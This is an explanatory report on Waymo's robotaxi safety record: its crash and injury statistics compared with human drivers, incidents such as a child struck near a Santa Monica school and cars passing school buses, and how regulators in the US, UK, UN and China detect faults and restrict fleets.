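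Waymo's recalls offer little sign that its repairs fix more than one kind of failure, since its cars entered closed freeway lanes again after each of two rounds of fixes. But recalls are a biased sample, because they don't include the failures that repairs prevented. Waymo could use its own records to check whether the number of new kinds of failure per million miles falls faster than it would if each repair fixed only one kind. It would have to compare results within the same cities and seasons, since a fleet driving in snow for the first time will have new kinds of failure however well its earlier repairs worked.

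## What does the crash record show, and does a better average settle the matter?

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to measure how often they are involved in crashes that injure people, but not yet how often they are involved in crashes that kill people. The injury record is very good. People who accept it can still disagree about whether the cars are safe enough, because a low average injury crash rate can hide careless driving in particular situations and doesn't show who bears the remaining risk.

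### Waymo's figures

The main peer-reviewed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), by Kris Kusano, who oversees safety data research at Waymo, and colleagues. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly. An earlier paper by Kusano's group, covering 7.1 million miles, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

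Waymo now publishes the same comparison for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes with | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

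The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates. The intervals treat the human rates as exact, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's counts. The serious-injury count could also rise, because Waymo takes severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 90 percent.

The benefit varies a lot between types of crash. These are the largest groups of injury crashes that involve one clear type of conflict:

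| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total. Leaving them out of both counts raises the overall reduction from 82 to 89 percent.

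Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, so a good early record could hide a bad recent update. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles over 68.6 million miles up to December 2025, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Data*. Up to June 2026, they had 0.56 over 92.1 million. That implies a rate of about 0.5 for the first half of 2026 alone, so this rough check shows no sign that safety got worse.

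### How to build a human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic counts from the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways. It then weights each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

The next step is to correct for crashes that nobody reported. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so

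true injury crashes = reported injury crashes ÷ (1 − 0.32),

which raises the human rate by 47 percent. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for airbags and serious injuries.

The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes because Waymo's figures do, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with the number of human crashes per mile driven makes Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

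The weighting by location matters more in some cities than others. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.86. Measured against the Los Angeles benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco rate would still be lower, but by 73 percent instead of 90.

Some differences remain. The traffic counts are annual averages, so Waymo can't compare its cars with human drivers at the same time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. None of the five cities gets much snow. Waymo's cars also drive a large share of their miles empty, with nobody on board to injure. But this can't explain most of the benefit, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which airbags deployed fell by the same 82 percent.

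Less obviously, the comparison also leaves out crashes that a robotaxi helps to cause without being hit. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane just past the entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive round it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes the crash using Waymo's own report. The comparison excludes it both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing hit the Waymo. Police records also leave out human drivers who help to cause a crash without being hit, but this omission favours robotaxis if they stop in strange places more often than people do.

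### Checks from outside the company

The insurance institute's study, by Teoh and colleagues, is the most useful independent check. They started with 1,692 federal crash records, according to Collision Repair Mag, and kept 736 after removing duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes on public roads. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes that the researchers judged serious enough to report to the police, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction is probably between 60 and 76 percent. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, close to Waymo's own result.

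IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also gives the results by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, based on few crashes. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than the 90 percent Waymo reported. The two studies cover different crashes and years, and Waymo's weighting by location probably also explains some of the gap.

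The institute still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. The researchers also had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, but they would have had to overlook about 140 reportable Waymo crashes for Waymo's true rate to be as high as the human one.

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024) found 76 percent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers over 3.8 million Waymo miles, and no bodily injury claims. A follow-up over 25 million miles found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86 and 90 percent, when it compared Waymo only with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage. But these studies are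 not fully independent, since Swiss Re worked with Waymo, and three of the first study's six authors also co-wrote Waymo's own comparison at 7.1 million miles.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction, and in another 12, someone crashed into a moving one. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. This fits the statistics well, but the crash descriptions again come from Waymo.

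Crash counts in the press need more careful reading. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate for crashes of all kinds fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall comes from a change in reporting rules. Until 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on a driveway, but the threshold for reporting property damage is now higher.

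The newspaper also quotes sceptics who point out that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify crashes. The concern is reasonable, because Cruise did give NHTSA a false report. Hiding enough injuries to change Waymo's result would be much harder, because Waymo would have to conceal several hundred crashes from injured people, other drivers, insurers and police. Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks they are probably much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only where companies are currently allowed to operate.

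### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Waymo is the only American company in the institute's data that discloses its driverless miles, so nobody could calculate a crash rate for the others. Zoox has reported 18 crashes in California this year, according to the Los Angeles Times, but it's impossible to tell whether that is a good record without knowing how many miles its cars drove.

Tesla reports 3.1 million miles driven with no employee on board, and Tesla Mag's headline claims that nobody was injured. Most of those miles were in Austin, where Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers would have about ten injury crashes at that rate, so zero would be a good result if Tesla counts injuries the same way. But Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m., and until recently stopped at 10, so they miss the most dangerous hours. The mileage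 is also far too small to measure serious injuries, since human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one serious crash over that distance.

Outsiders have less data on the Chinese operators. Baidu reports how far its cars drive, but calculating a crash rate also requires a count of crashes under a known reporting rule, and comparing that rate with human drivers' requires the human crash rate in the same cities. The American reporting order and Waymo's benchmarks don't provide either figure for Chinese cities.

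Waymo's results don't show how safe other companies' vehicles are. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo in San Francisco, although both ran similar services there. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that the best technology has fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the industry as a whole.

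### What the mileage shows about deaths

At Kalra and Paddock's national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, and in none of them did the Waymo appear to be at fault:

- San Francisco, January 2025 (the year is from Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*). A crash involving at least five other vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person.
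- The Phoenix area, September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by a car whose driver fled.
- Dallas, August 2026. A pedestrian died in a crash in which a Waymo was one of the vehicles involved.

Only the first two occurred within the 271.3 million miles. Two deaths, compared with about three expected at the human rate, are very weak evidence that the fleet is safer, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two or fewer deaths over that distance 43 percent of the time. The data are consistent with any death rate from about a twelfth of the human rate to two and a half times that rate.

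The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it includes freeways and country roads, and counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. Multiplying by 1.8, the average number of vehicles per crash, matches the way Waymo counts and raises the expected number to about five. The chance of two or fewer is then 10 percent, which is more encouraging but still weak evidence.

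A Waymo's own driving caused none of the deaths in these crashes. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 1.1 such deaths per 100 million miles, which is no lower than the human rate for deaths from all causes.

Waymo agrees it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths. It points instead to its simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations leave out any crash that only the software would cause.

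The serious-injury figures are better evidence, since the difference between 3 crashes and 58 is too large to be luck. But some future serious-injury crashes may involve a Waymo that did not cause them. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles up to June. On 26 July, a car struck a pedestrian there, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was seriously injured, so this may count as Waymo's first serious-injury crash in the city.

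### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving along 24th Street in Santa Monica at 17 mph, having just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, hurried between it and the SUV in front, and came out into the Waymo's path. The Waymo braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which is based on video from the school and the Waymo.

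Waymo said that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). If both figures are right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with the human driver, since energy depends on the square of the speed. The Robot Report noted that the claim was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video, and the NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give an impact speed.

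Even if Waymo's figures are right, they cover only what happened after the girl appeared. NHTSA also wants to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" before that, and how Waymo intends its cars to drive around schools, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The car was well below the 25 mph speed limit, but it had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier.

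If the Waymo had been going 15 mph instead of 17 and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less, so the square of its speed fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253. Stopping from 15 mph requires a fall of only 15² = 225.

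Waymo could therefore be right that its car reacted better than a person would have, even if its critics are also right that a careful driver would have been going more slowly. Waymo's comparison can't test the critics' claim, because the human driver in it is in the same situation and also going 17 mph.

### Is safer than human drivers safe enough?

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, makes the case for deploying driverless cars early. Kalra and Groves used models to compare introducing the cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. In the models, early deployment generally prevented more harm.

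Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year on the miles that driverless cars could take over. Cars that are 10 percent safer would save 10 lives a year. If cars that are 90 percent safer will arrive in ten years whether or not we deploy the first ones now, deploying now saves 100 lives before then. The strongest objection is that early deployment could delay the better cars. If an early disaster led the public to reject driverless cars and delayed the better ones by two years, 180 more people would die. Cruise lost its permits after a crash, but Waymo kept growing afterwards, so a wider backlash is far from certain.

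For everyday injuries, Waymo no longer needs the argument for allowing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, because its cars are much safer. The argument matters more for newer companies, but they have too little data to show that their cars are even 10 percent safer.

Under a standard called positive risk balance, driverless cars are acceptable if they cause less harm overall than the drivers they replace. Its great advantage is that outsiders can measure whether the cars meet it. Extra miles are unlikely to cancel Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injuries, because total miles would have to grow more than fivefold to do so.

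Koopman and Widen object that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk to vulnerable people. If deaths fell from 100 to 60 while pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30, the overall balance would be positive even though pedestrians were less safe. Waymo's data are good evidence against the simplest version of this objection, since injury crashes fell by 93 percent for pedestrians and 86 percent for cyclists. But the data can't rule out a transfer to smaller groups. Seven pedestrian crashes are too few to show whether children near schools or people in wheelchairs benefit as much as everyone else, and crash figures don't include patients whose ambulances are blocked.

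Koopman and Widen also argue that a driverless car should not drive negligently, however good the fleet's average safety record is. A person who drives past a stopped school bus can't excuse it by pointing to 20 years without a crash. Developers can reply that every human driver is sometimes careless, and that a fleet driving hundreds of millions of miles a year will make some mistakes that look negligent. Banning the fleet for one such mistake could send its passengers back to more dangerous drivers. This is a strong argument against withdrawing all the cars, but a weak one against making the company compensate the victim and correct the car's behaviour, as the law would expect of a careless person or their employer.

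Waymo bases its claim that its cars are safe enough on its safety case, not on its averages. The safety case's goal is "absence of unreasonable risk", which requires a company to examine each hazard and doesn't let it offset a dangerous response to school buses with good driving at intersections. As with any safety case, though, the company sets its own limits. Waymo answers that independent analysts examine the process, but outsiders can't judge how strict the limits are unless they can see them. The incidents involving closed lanes on Route 101 show why the limits matter. By Waymo's account, nothing collided, so its crash rate didn't change, yet California's DMV still barred the cars from freeways.

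## How are problems caught after deployment, and who can restrict the fleet?

Waymo reported no injuries when its cars passed school buses or drove into closed freeway lanes, so injury statistics barely reflect those failures. Operators and regulators have to find such problems in other ways, and someone needs the power to limit the fleet while engineers fix them.

### From a surprise to a repair

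An operator deals with a new problem in roughly eight steps, though some of them overlap.

| Step | What the company does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Collects hard braking, near misses, requests for help and complaints | The car makes its mistake smoothly and flags nothing |
| Triage | Sorts the logs and picks cases to study | The important case stays buried among harmless ones |
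| Root cause | Replays the event to find what produced the decision | Engineers find one cause and miss another |
| Interim limit | Keeps cars away from the roads, hours or weather involved | The limit is too narrow, or managers decide against one |
| Software change | Alters code, maps or training data | The repair fits only the reported case |
| Regression test | Reruns old scenarios to see whether the change broke anything | No old scenario contains the new interaction |
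| Release | Installs the new version, ideally on a few cars first | The whole fleet gets it before a rare fault can appear |
| Check | Compares the rate of the problem before and after | Nobody has counted the encounters, so there is no rate |

Problems are hard to detect because a car flags only what its software treats as unusual. According to Waymo's recall report, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), the sensors for detecting and avoiding people "remained fully functional" as the cars passed stopped school buses. That is reassuring about collisions, but it also means a violation may leave no near miss in the log. To catch such cases, a company can run a separate program over its logs that looks for every stopped school bus and checks whether the car waited, though this finds only violations of rules that somebody thought to include.

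Triage is difficult mostly because of the volume of events. With the mileage assumed earlier, 4,500 cars drive about 617,000 miles a day. If they flag one event per 100 miles, staff receive roughly 6,200 events a day. If staff review a random 1 percent of these, a fault that produces two flagged events a day has an 87 percent chance (0.99¹⁴) of escaping review for a week. Companies rank events instead of drawing them at random, which helps if the fault looks dangerous in the log. Requests for remote assistance are especially useful because they mark the moments when the software had low confidence, and a sudden rise in one type of request may be the earliest warning of a fault.

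Temporarily limiting where or when driverless cars operate protects people sooner than a repair can. Waymo imposed such limits within a day of its flood incident in San Antonio and its freeway incidents in May, but not around Austin's school buses. When the school district asked the company to stop driving during bus hours, Waymo "refused to cease operations", according to a district spokesman quoted in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

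The requested hours totaled more than eight a day and included both rush hours, so agreeing would have been expensive. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggests two cheaper options, putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus trackers to avoid the buses. He also asks whether people outside the company should help make such decisions.

Waymo finished its school-bus repair 56 days after the first known violation. That is quick for the car industry, where owners often have to take a recalled car to a garage. But a year later NHTSA was still trying to determine whether the repair had worked.

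### Safety performance indicators

A company can prepare for that check by defining safety performance indicators, a term from the UL 4600 standard. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or at least no longer credible, and the company has to change the car, the way it operates or the argument. Setting the threshold beforehand avoids the months of debate that can follow when an ordinary statistic gets worse.

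A company might claim that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses. If its fleet encounters 10,000 stopped buses a week, it would average one violation a week at the claimed limit, but some weeks would have more by chance. The threshold has to allow for that variation and still catch a real deterioration.

| Threshold, violations in a week | Chance of a false alarm at the claimed limit | Chance of an alarm if the rate is ten times higher |
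|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 99.95% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 99% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 78% |

Four is a sensible alarm threshold. It would cause about one false alarm a year, and if an update made the cars ten times worse, the company would almost certainly know within a week. Most violations injure nobody, so the alarm would probably come before anyone was hurt.

A cautious release weakens this check. If only 5 percent of the fleet had the new version, those cars would encounter 500 stopped buses in the week. Even at the worse rate, there would be a 61 percent chance (e^(−0.5)) that they committed no violations. The company would have to wait several weeks before extending the release, or test the new version on recorded bus encounters from the whole fleet.

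The indicator also needs a count that doesn't depend on the driving software. If the car fails to recognise a bus, its log contains neither an encounter nor a violation, and the indicator looks perfect. Cameras on the buses or human review of a sample of video can expose that error. Engineers also can't use indicators to monitor a claim that nobody has written down.

Regulators can set thresholds too. California now requires companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). During an event like the San Francisco blackout, a company that recorded its answering times would have clear evidence of a breach within the first minute.

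### What outsiders can detect

NHTSA collects crash data mainly through a standing order to developers and operators, last amended in April 2025. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives a company five days to report a driverless crash in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag deploys, or a tow truck removes a vehicle. The company must report lesser crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it must report a crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. The order applies for three years, and fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

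Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes, but an amended order gives them longer. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the agency often didn't follow up for several days anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly about notable crashes. The agency expects the amended order to take companies about 19,000 hours of work a year instead of 31,000. The longer deadline probably makes little difference in most investigations, but it would matter if one bad update caused several crashes in the same week.

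A bigger gap is that the order covers only crashes, which it defines as physical impacts. This includes a collision between two other cars that a robotaxi causes, even if nothing touches the robotaxi, but not a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance or drives past children leaving a school bus. NHTSA's opening summary of the school-bus case, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), listed no incidents reported by Waymo.

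Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of what happened. An outsider would need these details to connect a series of crashes to a software update.

#### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA can investigate incidents even when there was no crash. It normally starts with a preliminary evaluation and may move on to a more detailed engineering analysis. If it finds a safety defect, it can ask for a recall and eventually order one. A company that identifies a defect itself must notify the agency within five working days of deciding that the fault is a safety defect, so the repair may come before the notice. Waymo filed its school-bus recall on 10 December 2025, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026), more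 than three weeks after it had finished the update. NHTSA can later check the remedy through a recall query, as it is doing in that case.

The NTSB investigates more deeply but more slowly. Koopman expects its final report on the school-bus incidents to take 12 to 24 months. The board's recommendations are not binding, and he lists six to which NHTSA or its parent department gave responses the board considered unacceptable. He still thinks they are valuable, since other companies can learn from findings that Waymo might otherwise keep secret.

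#### Police, cameras and city records

Local detection depends heavily on whether cameras or witnesses are present. Koopman notes that Austin's school district caught so many violations because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta's relied on witnesses. A district without cameras could have the same problem and no record of it. Cameras also help with human drivers, since only about 2 percent of those caught in Austin offend again.

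An officer who issues a notice of noncompliance in California leaves it with the registration papers in the car. The company then has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer has marked it as urgent. The officer does not have to send the DMV a copy, and the California State Assembly found it unclear how police could check that the notice had arrived. The notice also has no specified penalty.

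The state's new reports on immobilised cars should be more informative. Companies must report how long each stop lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. Until now, the DMV has learned of such incidents only from social media and the news. But companies must report a stop only if somebody has to retrieve the car or take over the driving. Only about 60 of the 1,593 stoppages in the San Francisco blackout would have met that definition.

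The rules also require reports of hard braking, but only from cars with a testing permit. The DMV therefore loses this measure of near misses when a company moves to full deployment, where it drives most of its miles. City records are least complete in a crisis, when staff are busiest, and companies can withhold the missing data as trade secrets, as Waymo at first did with its blackout figures.

### Who can restrict a fleet?

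| Rules | What triggers action | Main powers | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Unreasonable risk or imminent hazard | Limit the fleet, roads, hours or weather; suspend or revoke permits | In force, with Waymo's driverless cars off freeways |
| US federal recall law | A safety defect | Require a remedy and check it | In force, with the school-bus query open |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Failure to meet safety or authorisation requirements | Change, suspend or withdraw authorisation; impose fines | Law since 2024, main scheme planned for 2027 |
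| UN regulations | National authorities decide | Audits, monitoring and approval of vehicle types | Adopted in June 2026 |
| China's permit freeze | The Wuhan outage | Stop new Level 4 permits | Began in April 2026, end unclear |

#### California

Under its 2018 rules, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it needed Cruise's agreement to halve the company's fleet in August 2023. Since 28 April 2026, it has been able to impose smaller restrictions without a company's agreement. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) mentions limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, and the department can also require a human in the car.

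The freeway ban of 11 November is a restriction of this kind. The DMV imposed it six days after three Waymo cars entered the closure near Burlingame on 5 November (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo could still drive on city streets, and it chose to suspend freeway trips in other states.

To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its corrections work, but the announced condition sets no numerical threshold. By the statistical rule of three, if the cars handled 3,000 freeway closures without an error, Waymo could claim with 95 percent confidence that they fail in at most one closure in 1,000. Many of those closures could be simulated if the DMV trusted the simulator.

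The state also demands more evidence before deployment. A company must submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas, and the DMV can have outside experts assess it, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A car of ordinary weight needs 100,000 test miles, half of them driverless. Even if all those miles were free of crashes, they would show only that the car crashes at most once per 33,000 miles, while human drivers have a reported crash about once per 500,000 miles. The safety case therefore has to provide most of the evidence that the car is safe, but the rules don't define the "unreasonable risk" it must rule out.

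The rules, which also allow driverless heavy trucks, may change again. Teamsters (2026), the drivers' union, reported a lawsuit, as well as a promise by Xavier Becerra, then a candidate for governor, to reverse the truck rules.

#### Federal law

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve driving software before a company puts it on the road. A recall doesn't usually take cars out of service, so the company normally decides whether to limit their use in the meantime. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) describes how Waymo chose to avoid highways before its June update. If a company refused to set such a limit, NHTSA would probably need a court order to stop its cars quickly. NHTSA has more leverage over Zoox, because it can attach conditions to Zoox's exemption or end it.

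#### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a vehicle may legally drive itself. The company behind the vehicle stays responsible for how it drives, and a service with nobody in charge on board needs a licensed operator. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a stricter standard than matching the average driver. Ministers can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and the Act makes it a crime to withhold certain safety information.

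It also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes, not to assign blame. The local licensing authority must consent to permits for taxi-like services, which gives British cities a power that Californian cities lack. These powers are mostly untested. As of June 2025, the government planned to start small passenger pilots in spring 2026 and the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

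#### The UN regulations

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted two versions of the same technical requirements. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a guide by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains how they differ. Countries that apply one version, UN Regulation No. 185, recognise each other's approvals of vehicle types. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, takes effect only when a country writes it into its own law, and is the version relevant to the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

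Both require audited safety management and monitoring after deployment. At a March session reported by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on these measures and on the safety case than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach suits software that changes every few weeks, since a car could pass a fixed test and then get an update that made it worse. It also makes the result depend on how well the auditors do their work. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the rules' entry into force about a month away, but a regulation like No. 185 normally takes at least six months. National authorities still make any decision to take cars off the road.

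#### China

After Baidu's cars stopped across Wuhan, China's industry ministry and other agencies suspended new permits for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews. According to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), the freeze also stopped companies from expanding or starting new tests, and it affected Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide. A freeze quickly limits exposure to a fault that other companies may share, but it also restricts companies that had no outage and leaves existing cars, including any with the fault, on the road. Pony.ai has since reaffirmed its growth target for the year, which suggests the freeze has eased or has exceptions.

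### Fast learning or proof first?

Developers argue that a fleet learns quickly from real roads, and that when a regulator holds it back, more people are also killed or injured. The injury figures support them. Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If a regulator kept 1,000 such cars off the road for a year, and each would have replaced 50,000 miles of human driving, there would be about 155 more injury crashes. The real number would be lower, because many robotaxi miles are empty or replace bus rides.

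Koopman replies that the public can't rely on a company's word that a fault is fixed. He estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars violated school-bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, while Waymo claims to do better than people. An unproven repair becomes more serious as the fleet grows. Waymo's fleet grew by 46 percent between its school-bus recall and its latest recalls, so if the repair had done nothing, the number of violations would have risen by about as much.

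He proposes something like the points system for human drivers, in which repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop operating in the conditions where they occurred. The points would need scaling because Waymo, at two million miles a week, was driving as far as about 8,000 average Americans, who would also collect some citations between them. Violations per stopped bus would be a fairer measure. But Waymo's cars share their software, so a few violations after a claimed repair should count for more than the same number by unrelated people.

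These positions are easier to reconcile if the restriction fits the fault. Keeping Waymo off freeways, or away from school buses for a few hours a day, gives up only a small part of the safety benefit, much less than freezing the whole fleet would. A regulator could also let a company keep its current cars but not add any until the relevant indicator has stayed below its threshold for a set number of encounters.

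The companies also argue that separate state and city rules create a patchwork. The UN's economic commission for Europe made a similar case for its regulations, which it expects to prevent "fragmented national approaches". This argument is most convincing for equipment, because a carmaker can't sensibly build a different car for every state. California requires a voice link and an external sign that the car is driving itself, and Covington thinks federal law might override such design rules. Local limits on roads and hours are much less of a burden, because a company can use a map setting to change where and when its cars drive.

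Koopman also wants federal tests of how driverless cars handle school buses, red lights, crosswalks and rail crossings. He accepts that passing them would not prove a car safe, but they would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give NHTSA firmer grounds for a recall if a car passed the tests but later failed in traffic.

### What aviation does differently

American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially since 1976. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects the reports, removes the names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines also pool flight data in a separate programme, so one airline can learn that others are having trouble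 with the same approach to an airport.

Robotaxi companies have no established system for sharing near misses. If they did, Zoox and Tesla could have tested their cars for Waymo's school-bus problem as soon as Waymo understood it. Some lessons would not transfer, because another company's software may have no feature for clearing the way for buses, but the situation would still be a useful test.

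Companies may be reluctant to give rivals details of their software, and a promise of leniency could protect a company that ought to lose its permit. A reporting scheme could avoid much of both problems by sharing the situation and the outcome but not the code, and by leaving regulators free to restrict the cars. It could also take confidential reports from remote assistants and depot workers, who may notice that a queue is growing or a repair isn't working before the problem appears in any official count.
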